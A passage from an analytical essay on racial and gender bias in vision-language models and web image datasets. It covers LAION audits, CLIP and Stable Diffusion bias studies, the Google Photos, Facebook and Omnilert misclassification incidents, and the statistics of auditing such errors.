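where $P(x,c)$ is how often pictures of kind $x$ appear with caption $c$, $P(x)$ and $P(c)$ are their separate frequencies, and $k$ is a constant. The fraction compares the real co-occurrence with what random pairing would produce. Statisticians call its logarithm pointwise mutual information.

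Suppose "nurse" appears in 4 of every 1,000 captions for pictures of women and 1 of every 1,000 for pictures of men. The logarithms of these rates differ by ln 4, or 1.39. CLIP's $\tau$ is about 0.01, so the similarities differ by only about 0.014. But the scoring formula divides by $\tau$ again, so "nurse" gets four times as much weight for a woman as for a man, relative to a word that is equally common in both sets of captions. The loss does not depend on whether the word describes the woman, her uniform or the hospital behind her.

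### The audit of LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web pictures with their alt-text, the short descriptions that websites attach to images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the roughly 376 million pictures they could still download. A detection program drew boxes around people, and the team discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million pictures. Classifiers then labelled each person's perceived gender and race, though human annotators often disagreed about race because it is hard to judge by eye.

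About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. About 28% showed white people, roughly four times the share that showed Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes had no clear race label. Only 17% of the pictures with people showed both men and women, so even a caption that describes the whole scene usually accompanies people of one gender.

Girrbach and colleagues think CLIP models treat men as the default because there are more men in the training data. In the ideal formula above, numbers alone wouldn't have this effect, because dividing by $P(x)$ cancels out the size of the group. Men would also have to appear more often with general words such as "person". A real network may not follow the formula exactly.

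The team next collected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of them with its share of the whole dataset:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{share beside crime words}}{\text{share overall}} - 1$$

| Group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
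| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people therefore had about three times their usual share beside crime words, and Black people about one and a half times theirs. White people were probably still the largest group there, because they appeared in more than half of all boxes with a clear race label.

A crime word in a caption doesn't always mean that the person in the picture is accused of a crime. The list includes "thief" and "terrorist", but also "assault", "arrest", "acquittal" and "prosecution", which could appear with a picture of a victim, a police officer or a lawyer. This distinction may matter less in training than one would hope. CLIP's loss pulls the picture and the word together in either case, unless the rest of the caption and the scene let the network tell the cases apart.

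### How well the data predict the model

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether such patterns reach the models by comparing how strongly words that describe people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", lean male or female in the dataset and in the models. They used only words that appeared in at least 100 captions, which left 2,261 from one published list and 356 from another.

For the dataset, they found every caption containing a word, kept those whose pictures showed only men or only women, and calculated the women's share. For CLIP, they measured how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

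$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

Here $F$ is a set of pictures of women and $M$ is a set of pictures of men. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every word on the same scale. They also tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. They gave each version prompts such as "a picture of a sailor", aimed for 100 pictures per word that each showed one person, and counted the women.

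They then drew the straight line that best predicted each model's lean from the dataset's. The usual measure of such a fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (m_c - \hat m_c)^2}{\sum_c (m_c - \bar m)^2}$$

where $m_c$ is the model's lean for word $c$, $\hat m_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar m$ is the average lean. An $R^2$ of 1 means that every word falls on the line, and 0 means that the line predicts no better than the average.

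With the larger word list, $R^2$ for CLIP was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which photos of men and women the team used, and was highest with photos from LAION-400M itself. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. Across the main tests, a straight line predicts roughly 60–70% of the variation in gender bias. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, but the fit was weaker for the second word list, which has more adjectives that often describe things other than people.

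$R^2$ measures how well the line predicts differences between words, not how much bias the model has, so this result does not mean that 60–70% of the bias comes from the data. Three invented models illustrate this.

| Word | Women in the data | Model that copies | Model that exaggerates | Model that adds men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sailor | 20% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| client | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
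| dancer | 80% | 80% | 95% | 60% |

All three have an $R^2$ of exactly 1, although two of them show different proportions from their data. Some amplification could therefore be hidden in the part of the variation that the line explains.

A good fit also doesn't prove that the captions caused the bias. LAION-400M excluded any image-caption pair that OpenAI's CLIP scored below 0.3 for similarity. If CLIP rated a male nurse 0.014 less similar to the word "nurse" than a female one, some male nurses near the cut-off would have been dropped, and CLIP's bias would have shaped the data. Shared labelling errors could also raise the correlation, since the audit's classifier sometimes used clothing to guess the gender of people who were mostly hidden. The effect was probably small, because human checkers never found the classifier confusing men with women.

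The Stable Diffusion result depends on another assumption by Girrbach and colleagues, that their collection has similar patterns to LAION-5B, a larger one. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, which *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) audits separately. Despite these reservations, I think the simplest explanation of the strong fit is that the models learned much of their gender lean from the captions. We would expect this from the training method, and the same ranking of thousands of words is unlikely to appear in both places by chance.

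The result for race was inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. Black people make up about 7% of the boxes, so a word with 100 captions might come with only seven pictures of Black people, and chance alone could easily make that four or ten. The dataset clearly links Black and Middle Eastern people with crime words more often than their numbers would suggest, but the study doesn't show how much of that link passes into CLIP.

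### What the straight line leaves out

Some of the unexplained variation may come from indirect associations. If "stethoscope" appears mostly with men and "physician" often appears with "stethoscope", a model could link "physician" with men even when captions containing that word are evenly divided between men and women. Girrbach and colleagues counted only direct co-occurrences, and they think including indirect ones is the most promising way to improve the prediction.

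The relationship between data and model may also be curved. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers suspect an S-shape, in which words with a moderate gender skew in the data produce pictures with a stronger one. But when they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, $R^2$ rose by only one to three percentage points. Many words that appeared mainly with women in the data still produced mainly pictures of men. A curve based only on the share of women could not explain this if other words with the same share produced pictures of women.

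A third possibility is that the models amplify the patterns they learn. Zhao and colleagues made this idea well known in 2017 with an image model trained on pictures in which women cooked more often than men. The model exaggerated the difference when it labelled new pictures.

A model can amplify a gender imbalance in its training data without having learned the wrong proportions. Suppose 67 of 100 pictures of cooks show women, and the cook's gender is clear in 60 of the 100. For each of the other 40, the model gives "woman" a score of 0.67. If it always outputs the label with the higher score, it will label all 40 as women, which brings the total to about 80 of the 100 cooks. Labelling a random 67% of the unclear pictures "woman" would keep the proportions right but lower the expected accuracy on those pictures from 67% to 56%, so a developer who wants the fewest errors will also get the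 amplification.

### Whether image generators amplify bias

Later work on image generators has made the claim harder to assess. In a first comparison, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify gender bias in occupations by 12.57% on average. But training captions often state a person's gender or give other details, while researchers usually write bare prompts such as "a photo of a mechanic".

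Suppose that 20 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women, and that 12 of those 20 have captions that say "female mechanic". The other 88 captions don't mention gender, and 8 of them, or 9%, accompany pictures of women. A generator that produced 9% women for "mechanic" would exactly match the pictures with those 88 captions, but compared with all 100 pictures, it would seem to have cut women's share by more than half. Girrbach and colleagues also compared all captions containing a word with pictures from prompts that didn't mention gender, so this mismatch could account for some of their unexplained variation.

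*Fair Diffusion* (2023) compared gender bias in LAION-5B and in Stable Diffusion's pictures for each occupation, and found no clear tendency for the model to amplify it. The bias was stronger in the generated pictures for some occupations and weaker for others, such as designer.

More recent evidence points to a preference for men that runs against some stereotypes. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on pictures of workers whose gender was hidden. The models mostly avoided mentioning gender when asked to describe the scene, but when they had to guess, they answered "male" for 88–97% of the hairdressers. Since 92% of American hairdressers are women, models that exaggerated the stereotype would have answered "female".

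The researchers also examined the models' internal layers, which process a picture in successive stages. Associations with women were often present in the middle layers but faded before the output, while associations with men grew stronger. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used the US labour force as their benchmark, so their result doesn't show whether the preference for men came from the training data or arose in the models. The result resembles the Stable Diffusion finding that words seen mostly with women often produced images of men.

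### Whether more data dilutes bias

Adding more of the same data to a dataset leaves the proportion of biased examples unchanged, so a larger dataset dilutes bias only if the added data is less biased.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, which has 2.3 billion English-language image-text pairs. They ran 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one through a program that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive text. It flagged 0.298% of the first sample and 0.344% of the second, a relative increase of 15%. The paper's often-quoted figure of "nearly 12%" is more cautious because it compares the top of the first sample's margin of error with the bottom of the second's.

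The increase may not be due to size, because LAION-2B's makers also lowered the minimum CLIP similarity for accepted pairs from 0.3 to 0.28. When Girrbach and colleagues ran the same kind of program on LAION-400M, they noticed that many of the highest hate scores went to sexual content.

The 2023 study also tested the largest CLIP-type model that had a version trained on each dataset. For each of 597 standardised portraits, the model had to choose among eight captions: "human being", four animal terms, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14% in the version trained on the smaller dataset to 77% in the version trained on the larger one.

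A year later, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, added two smaller models and found that the direction of the effect depended on the model. The table shows how often each model chose "criminal" for men.

| Model | Black men, 400M pairs | Black men, 2B pairs | White men, 400M pairs | White men, 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89% | 49% | 63% | 27% |
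| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99% | 80% | 89% | 33% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 12% | 77% | 8% | 61% |

More data made the smaller models less likely to call men criminals and the larger model much more likely to do so. But these rates reflect both how readily a model calls anybody a criminal and how differently it treats each group. In the ViT-B-32 model, the rates for Black and white men both fell, but the gap between them grew from 10 percentage points to 46. (Another comparison in the paper implies that the gap grew by about 14 points.) In the larger model, the gap grew from 4 points to 16. It shrank only in ViT-B-16, from 26 points to 23.

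The choice of captions seriously weakens this test. The model had to pick one of eight, and the only harmless option was "human being", which few people would write under a portrait. In OpenAI's own test, adding "child" to a similar list removed most of the offensive labels for young children. Birhane and colleagues concede that a different list, or a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse their results. They reply that they followed the standard procedure, used OpenAI's own categories and carefully controlled photos, and still could not avoid the harmful effect.

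I find this reply only partly convincing. The models chose from the same list for every photo, so the list alone can't explain why Black men received the label more often than white men. It could explain much of the change between datasets. Raising one caption's similarity by 0.01 multiplies its weight relative to another caption by 2.7, which can change the winning label on many photos at once when the two captions have nearly equal scores. The models also differed in batch size and other training settings. Their developers released only one full training run for most combinations, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary if they trained the same model again.

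A different test gave the opposite result for the larger model. In *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2023), Lui, Chia and colleagues generated pictures of chefs, doctors, pilots and other workers, then edited each one to show a Black, white, East Asian or Indian person in the same scene. They asked the models to name the occupation and measured how much the score for the right answer varied across the four versions. On their scale, where 1 means no variation, ViT-L-14 improved from 0.862 with LAION-400M to 0.908 with LAION-2B. The smaller ViT-B-32 improved from 0.835 to 0.849.

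OpenAI's ViT-B-32 model did better still, at 0.884, with a training set of about 400 million pairs. Lui and colleagues suggest that OpenAI selected its data more carefully, but outsiders can't check this because the company never released it. Even so, the score differed more between two datasets of similar size than it did after a fivefold increase in size.

More data may also help a model learn subtler prejudices. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the judgements of character that people make from faces alone. They found that the larger a CLIP model's dataset was, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled that of human biases. The additional data that makes a model better at naming a pilot's occupation could therefore also lead it to learn more of what people wrongly infer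 from a face.

### The same question in text models

Researchers can study more closely when these associations form in language models, because some developers have released both the training text and copies of the model saved during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they measured which version the model found more likely and which adjective appeared more often near "Italy" in samples of the training text, relative to chance.

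The two measures were unrelated before training. By step 2,000 they were positively correlated, and they stayed so through the rest of the first training stage, when the model learns from general text. In one model, OLMo 2 1B, most of the rise in bias came in the first 7% of that stage, while the model was learning basic language skills. Later training in following instructions left the correlation largely in place.

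Yahia and colleagues also compared ten models that differed only in their random starting conditions. Overall bias scores on one test varied by about 4 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. If image models vary as much, it would be risky to draw conclusions from single training runs, which the LAION comparisons mostly had to rely on.

Some skews in a finished language model follow the word counts less closely. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) found in *How Far Can Bias Go?* that only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones in Dolma, the training text of an earlier OLMo model. The model under-represented women slightly more than the text did. Instruction training then reduced the imbalance, but stereotypes about particular jobs remained.

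The newer OLMo 3 can show the opposite imbalance. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia and Hoyle (2026) asked it for stories about workers without stating their gender. It made the workers women more often than US employment figures would predict, except in heavily male jobs. The instruction-training examples contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, a difference Gadhia and Hoyle consider too small to explain the result. The cause may be how women are described in those examples, or it may be another stage of training. Counting gendered words would not reveal either.

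## What one mislabelled photo can prove

A model can learn from its training captions to link a group of people with a word, but a bad label can also have other causes. Many people took the "gorillas" label in Google Photos as proof of biased training data, and two former Google employees later blamed the data too. The screenshot shows only that the app had a gorilla category, that photos of a Black woman scored high enough to be put in it, and that no later check kept them out.

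Blaming the data implies that the same system would not have made the mistake if it had been trained on better data. Only Google could have run that comparison, and it has not published one.

### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | Evidence that would show it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Too few Black people in the training set | counts by skin tone, and fewer errors after retraining with more Black people | two unnamed former employees say so, without figures |
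| Poor exposure of dark skin | different labels for the same face when the light or contrast changes | Google's Yonatan Zunger mentioned contrast and lighting, and the photos came from a concert |
| A threshold that ignored how harmful this error is | the photos' scores and the rule for showing "gorilla" | Zunger's plan for "words to be careful about" suggests that no special rule existed |
| Ape categories on the list | a harmless label for the same photos without those categories | "gorillas" was on the list |
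| A learned racist association | photos of Black people among the training pictures for "gorilla" | nothing |

The error may have required several of these causes together. For example, the app could not have labelled the photo "gorilla" without a gorilla category, however poor its training set was.

The former employees' explanation, that the training set had too few Black people in it, has the best support because they worked on the technology. But such a shortage should make a classifier worse at recognising Black people in general, and it doesn't explain why the wrong answer was "gorilla" rather than "dog" or "statue". Alciné also wrote that the app did this only with "photos I have with her". If the shortage were the whole explanation, some of his photos of other Black people would probably have been mislabelled too.

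Poor exposure would fit that pattern better, since bad light at one concert could have spoiled all the pictures. Google could have checked this by brightening the photos and running the classifier again, or by testing it on photos of the same woman taken in daylight.

The threshold matters because some wrong labels do far more harm than others. Let $p$ be the chance that a label is right, $b$ the benefit of showing a right one and $h$ the harm of showing a wrong one. Showing the label does more good than harm on average when

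$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h \quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

If $b$ and $h$ are equal, the app should show any label that is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong "gorilla" label does 10,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the app should show it only when it is more than 99.99% likely to be right. A single threshold can't suit both cases. But nobody outside Google knows what scores the classifier gave the concert photos. If it scored "gorilla" above 0.9999, the app would have shown the label even under the stricter rule.

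A fixed-category classifier could have learned a racist association from the pictures Google collected for "gorilla", if some were photos of Black people that someone on the web had captioned with that word. Google's 2013 system used 5,000 training pictures per category, few enough for one employee to look through in a day. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this kind of check for CLIP in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. They tested CLIP for stereotypes using 374 words, then found examples of the same stereotypes in a large collection used to train CLIP models.

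The comparison of Black people with apes is common enough for a collection of images from the web to contain it. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images with animal characters, cites research documenting the comparison and notes that similar hateful images, now made with AI, have appeared on social media. The model behind the 2015 mislabelling could therefore have learned the association from its training data, but this is not evidence that it did.

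### OpenAI's test of CLIP

OpenAI's 2021 test of CLIP on 10,000 face photos was in effect a controlled version of the incident. The photos came from FairFace, a collection labelled by race, gender and age. For each photo, the model had to choose among 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related categories and four non-human ones: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" (Agarwal, Krueger et al., 2021, *Evaluating CLIP*). It put 4.9% of all the faces in a non-human category, but 14.4% of Black people's faces (confidence interval 12.6% to 16.4%).

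| Category chosen | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human | 14.4% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Crime-related | 16.4% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 10.8% | 19.7% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Either | 30.8% | 30.4% | 32.0% | 14.5% | 21.7% | 6.3% | 1.3% |

This is much better evidence of a difference between groups than a screenshot, because the researchers knew who was in the pictures, gave the model the same list for every face and counted the correct results as well as the errors.

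The bottom row, which adds the other two, shows that Black, white and Indian people received offensive labels about equally often. But Black people were much more likely to get animal labels, and white people were much more likely to get crime-related ones, so a report that combined the two kinds of error would have shown almost no gap between Black and white people. This complicates the idea that the model simply found Black faces unfamiliar. Darkness of skin doesn't fully explain the animal labels either, since white people received them more often than Latino or Middle Eastern people did.

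The list of categories itself had a large effect. Adding "child" sharply cut the offensive labels for young people. The list may also have worked better for some races than others. For example, captions seldom mention that someone is white, so "white man" may have been a weak match for photos of white men. Testing this conjecture would require a list with plain words such as "man" and "woman".

### Why later tests disagree

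Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, repeated the test with a smaller version of CLIP. OpenAI's paper did not include the wording of its categories, so they used the standard form "a photo of a ...". The model put 0.2% of both Black and white people in a non-human category, and no group had a higher rate. With roughly 1,500 faces per racial group, 0.2% is about three faces. But the model also put 26.9% of white people in a crime-related category.

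OpenAI had trained both versions on the same 400 million pairs of pictures and text. A difference in training data can't explain why one made this error on Black faces about 70 times as often as the other. Berg and colleagues changed both the model and the wording, so either or both could be the cause. The training data may still have contributed, since both models may have learned the association even though only one test revealed it. But the result shows that even a high error rate is weak evidence about the training set unless researchers also vary that set.

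A third test, in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024), produced much higher figures. It used faces from videos of 5,567 people in seven countries, and gave several models the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories, plus "people" and "face", as possible labels. On average, the models gave 72.9% of the darkest-skinned people harmful labels, mostly primates, compared with 21.6% of lighter-skinned people.

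Hazirbas and colleagues counted a result as harmful if at least three of a model's top five labels were on a list of primates, pigs and cockroaches, so the 72.9% figure doesn't mean that the models' first choice was an ape that often. The categories included only two plain words for a human being, so a result with "face" first and "people" second could still count as harmful. This inflates the rates for everybody, but the difference between skin tones remains.

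| Test | Categories | What counts as an error | Black or darkest-skinned | White or lighter-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 21 | first choice is non-human | 14.4% | 5.5% |
| Berg and colleagues | 21 | first choice is non-human | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Hazirbas and colleagues | about 1,000 | at least three of the top five are harmful | 72.9% | 21.6% |

The videos also offer some evidence about what caused the 2015 error. For 245 people (4.4%), the models gave harmful labels in every video. One badly lit recording can't explain this, though some people may have recorded all their videos in the same room with the same camera. Errors can evidently cluster on particular people, as they did on Alciné's friend. Zunger had suggested that an obscured face could confuse a classifier, but masks and glasses made harmful labels less common in this test, perhaps because they gave the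 models other things to label.

Birhane and colleagues tested open CLIP models on standardised portraits, which controlled the lighting. They report that the animal categories scored close to zero in every model, which would fit the exposure explanation, but in the next sentences they say that the models did choose those categories. Their list of categories also included "human being", so better lighting was not the only difference from OpenAI's test.

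No published repeat of the animal-label test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026 has come to light. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, reused the crime and animal categories for multilingual versions of CLIP, but reported differences between groups rather than a separate rate for animals. Other recent work measures related problems:

- *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found accuracy gaps between groups on FairFace of 0.6 to 6.6 percentage points across 12 models that combine vision and language.
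- *Melange* (2026) tested 23 such models and found that when they gave a non-neutral answer, it overwhelmingly matched a human stereotype. By its fairness score, the models did best on race and religion and worst on age and appearance.
- *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge skin tone. For the second-darkest of six types, Gemini was right 95.8% of the time and Qwen 5.0%.

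None of these results shows how likely a current model is to call a person an ape. Many current models can also describe a photo in free text, such as "two friends at a concert", instead of choosing a label from a fixed list.

Several causes probably combined to produce the 2015 mislabelling. It could not have happened without a category for apes, and a rule requiring much more certainty before applying that label might have prevented it. Having too few photos of Black people in the training set probably made the mistake more likely, and poor light may explain why it affected one set of photos. A racist association is also possible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

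### Why testing before launch misses rare errors

Suppose a classifier fails on 1% of photos of Black people, and its developers test it on 50 such photos. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

or about 61%. At the 0.2% rate in the replication, it is 90%. At the 14.4% rate in OpenAI's test, it is only 0.04%, so 50 photos would almost certainly have exposed the fault. Ten photos would still have missed it 21% of the time.

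Assuming that the photos are independent overstates the chance of finding the problem when several show the same person. If the 50 photos show only five employees, and the classifier fails on every photo of 1% of people, the chance of missing the problem is $0.99^5$, or 95%. So the former employees' complaint that Google had asked too few colleagues to try the feature is plausible, and more photos of the same colleagues would have helped little.

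After launch, the numbers work the other way. According to Selier (2024), in *Ask Photos*, people upload more than 6 billion photos to Google Photos every day. Suppose that one in 20 shows a Black person and that the classifier mislabels only one in a million of those. That still makes 300 offensive labels a day. In general, if $N$ photos each have a small chance $q$ of failing, the chance of at least one failure is

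$$1-(1-q)^N \approx 1-e^{-qN}$$

which is close to 1 whenever $qN$ is more than about 5. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with Google's Photos team after the incident, described such an error to The New York Times as "the poisoned needle in a haystack".

This also limits what the incident can say about its cause. By Bayes' rule, seeing evidence $E$ changes the odds that the training data was faulty as follows:

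$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{faulty data})}{P(E \mid \text{good data})}$$

Let $E$ be "at least one Black user finds this label". If faulty data leads to one error in 1,000 photos and good data to one in 10 million, a service that handles 300 million photos of Black people would make, on average, 300,000 errors with the faulty data and 30 with the good data. If users notice most of them, $E$ is nearly certain either way. The fraction is then close to 1, so the incident hardly changes the odds.

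The number of users affected would be much more informative. If the app had mislabelled one in seven photos of Black people, as CLIP did, many other users would probably have found the same folder in the app's first month. News coverage centred on Alciné, which suggests a lower rate or errors concentrated on a few people, though some users may have seen the label and told nobody.

### The Facebook and Omnilert cases

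In September 2021, Facebook apologised for an automatic prompt that asked viewers of a video of Black men whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that the Daily Mail had uploaded the video more than a year earlier, in June 2020. Facebook called the prompt an "unacceptable error", disabled the recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause.

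The prompt was insulting regardless of its cause, so one case was enough to establish harm. But one case doesn't show how often Facebook's system made this mistake, or whether the mistake came from the pictures. The video showed a white man as well as Black men, and the prompt applied to the whole video. A system that recommends topics might also use titles or viewers' comments, in which case racist comments could have contributed.

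On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's AI system made a different sort of error outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system, which looks for guns in footage from the school district's 7,000 cameras, mistook a student's crisp packet for a weapon. Police pointed guns at the student, a Black 16-year-old named Taki Allen, and handcuffed him. Omnilert told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way he held it made it look like a gun. Allen, who had seen the image, said it "looked like a bag of chips".

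His grandfather asked whether racial bias had played a part. The school district replied that "all alerts are based on objects, not individuals", The Banner reported. That doesn't settle the matter, because a program that looks only for objects could still make more mistakes about objects in dark hands. But the single alert can't establish bias either. Suppose half of the people on camera are Black. A false alarm from an unbiased detector then has a 1 in 2 chance of falling on a Black person. If the detector is twice as likely to make the error with Black people, the chance is 2 in 3. One false alarm therefore multiplies the odds of that bias by only

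$$\frac{2/3}{1/2} = \frac{4}{3}$$

Twenty separate false alarms, all involving Black people, would multiply the odds of bias by more than 300. A staged trial in which people of different skin tones held the same bag in the same light would be even better evidence.

The threshold rule also gives a different result for guns, because people could die if the system misses one. If a correct alert does 100 times as much good as a false one does harm, the system should send an alert whenever the chance of a gun is above about 1%. Most alerts near that threshold would be false. A detector that raises a false alarm may therefore be working as its designers intended, provided that people check its alerts before calling the police.

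People did check the alert in this case, and police still came. Omnilert's staff passed the image on at 7:04 p.m., and the district's safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes. The principal, who didn't know this, reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17, and armed police arrived at 7:23. Four students sued the company, the school district and the county on 17 November 2026, according to Eberhart's *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (2026). Maryland's education inspector general found no bias in the system but found a failure in the school's procedures, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. To rule out bias, an investigator would need a staged trial or false-alarm rates for each group.

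### What incident records leave out

The public learns of an error only if someone notices it, shares it and attracts a journalist's attention. Anyone can understand a screenshot of the word "gorillas" over a picture of two friends. But a job applicant who deserved a score of 74 and got 61 from a model usually sees neither number, nor the other applicants' scores. A company that produced 1,000 offensive labels and 100,000 unfair hiring scores might well get one news story about the labels and none about the scores.

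The same selection affects comparisons between groups. Zunger said that Google's app had once labelled people of all races as dogs, but a white user who found himself in a folder of dogs might have laughed and not reported it. Reported errors could therefore mostly involve Black people even if the classifier made mistakes equally often for everyone. Fear of bad publicity may also lead companies to work hardest on the errors that look worst in a screenshot.

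Incident databases have the same gaps because they draw on news reports. The AI Incident Database has 23 press reports on the Google Photos case and groups similar events under the first one reported, so the number of entries is not a count of errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news sources.

Such records can also make a cause look more certain than it is. An automated classifier filed the Google Photos case under "unequal performance across groups", and the AI Incident Database shows that nobody has corrected its labels by hand. That description may well be right, but the news stories contain no error rates for any group. OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025) describes the false alert as leading "directly" to the police action, although the district's staff had already cancelled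 the alert. A researcher who counted the categories in these databases would partly be counting journalists' guesses and classifiers' predictions.

### Why blocking a label hides the evidence

After Google stopped its app from showing the label "gorilla", users could no longer see errors with that word, whether or not the classifier had improved. Years without a new complaint are therefore no evidence that Google fixed the classifier. Facebook's decision to disable its recommendation feature had the same effect.

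Blocking a label can also leave the original mistake uncorrected. If engineers remove "gorilla" from a fixed list, a photo that used to match it may get the next-best label, such as "statue", or no label. The photo is still missing from a search for "people", but users are unlikely to publicize that omission.

OpenAI's researchers could measure CLIP's errors because they were able to add "gorilla" to the list of possible labels and count the resulting mistakes. Google could run a similar test without exposing anyone to the insult. It could hide the word from users and record how often the classifier would have applied it to photos of people who had agreed to the test.

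## What an audit measures

An audit is a planned measurement of a dataset or model against stated groups, harms and standards. If Google ran a hidden test of its "gorilla" label, that would be an audit. An auditor decides what to count before seeing any results, unlike a user who finds a bad label by chance.

### Three kinds of audit

A composition audit counts how many people from each group are in a dataset. Someone who scrolls through 100 random pictures will probably notice if almost everyone is white. But a group that makes up 1% of the dataset has a 37% chance of not appearing in those 100 pictures, so someone who doesn't see the group can't tell whether it is rare or missing.

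An association audit measures whether a group appears with something else, such as a word in the caption, more or less often than expected by chance. A single picture cannot show this, because a news photo of a Middle Eastern man with "arrest" in its caption may be accurate. Girrbach and colleagues had to count across a whole collection to find the link between Middle Eastern people and crime words. At least for gender, such counts also predicted much of the bias in models trained on web images.

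A model audit reports error rates separately for each group, a practice called disaggregated evaluation, so that the average doesn't hide a failure on a small group. The auditor needs the right answer for every test picture, from a source that doesn't share the model's faults.

A dataset can pass one of these audits and fail another. An image dataset with equal numbers of men and women would pass a composition audit even if every woman in it was shown in a kitchen.

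### Counting the faces in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a collection of billions of captioned web pictures, far too many to label by hand. For the June 2026 audit *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Iris Dominguez-Catena and two colleagues sampled 1,004,277 of its links, about half from the English-language part and half from the multilingual part. They managed to download 464,161 pictures. A program searched these for faces, and the team discarded any smaller than 48 by 48 pixels, which left 79,902 faces. Two more programs, FairFace (built with the face collection of the same name) and DeepFace, estimated each person's age, gender and race.

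Both programs classified 50–60% of the faces as white, and in both sets of results Black, Indian and Latino people each had less than an equal share. People aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented. FairFace classified 57–61% of the faces as male, and DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. The part with multilingual captions was only slightly more varied by race than the part with English captions, and its majority of men was larger.

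The usual margin of error for a share $p$ measured on $n$ faces is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of random samples give an estimate within this margin of the true share. The margin is widest when $p$ is one half, where it is 0.51 percentage points for the 37,331 faces from the English part. The margin depends on the number of faces in the sample, not the size of the collection, so it hardly matters that the team sampled only about 0.02% of the dataset's links.

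The half-point margin of error covers only random sampling error. FairFace and DeepFace classified the same faces, yet their estimates of the share of men differed by at least nine points. More than half of the sampled links returned no picture, and the margin does not account for whether the missing pictures showed different kinds of people from those that loaded. The links came from a cleaned version of LAION-5B released in 2024, so the results may not apply to the original version, which earlier image generators were trained on.

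The labelling tool, FairFace, was also less accurate for some groups than for others. On its own benchmark, it gave the right race for 93.7% of white faces but only 75.4% of the rest. At those rates, if a collection were exactly half white, FairFace would report 46.9% white if it never mistook anyone else for white, and 59.2% if all its mistakes on other people went that way. An error of this size is too small to explain the gap between the white majority in LAION-5B and the roughly 17% that each of six equal groups would have. It could easily change the ranking of the smaller groups, and the two programs did disagree about whether Asian or Middle Eastern people were more common.

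An equal split is a debatable standard because the six groups aren't the same size in the world or online. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that no single mix is best for every purpose and that a balanced dataset doesn't always produce the fairest model.

### Ducher's Z

The same audit measured associations with a formula called Ducher's Z. Let $p_g$ be the share of faces in group $g$, $p_y$ the share with some trait $y$, and $p_{gy}$ the share with both. If the two occur together more often than chance would predict, then

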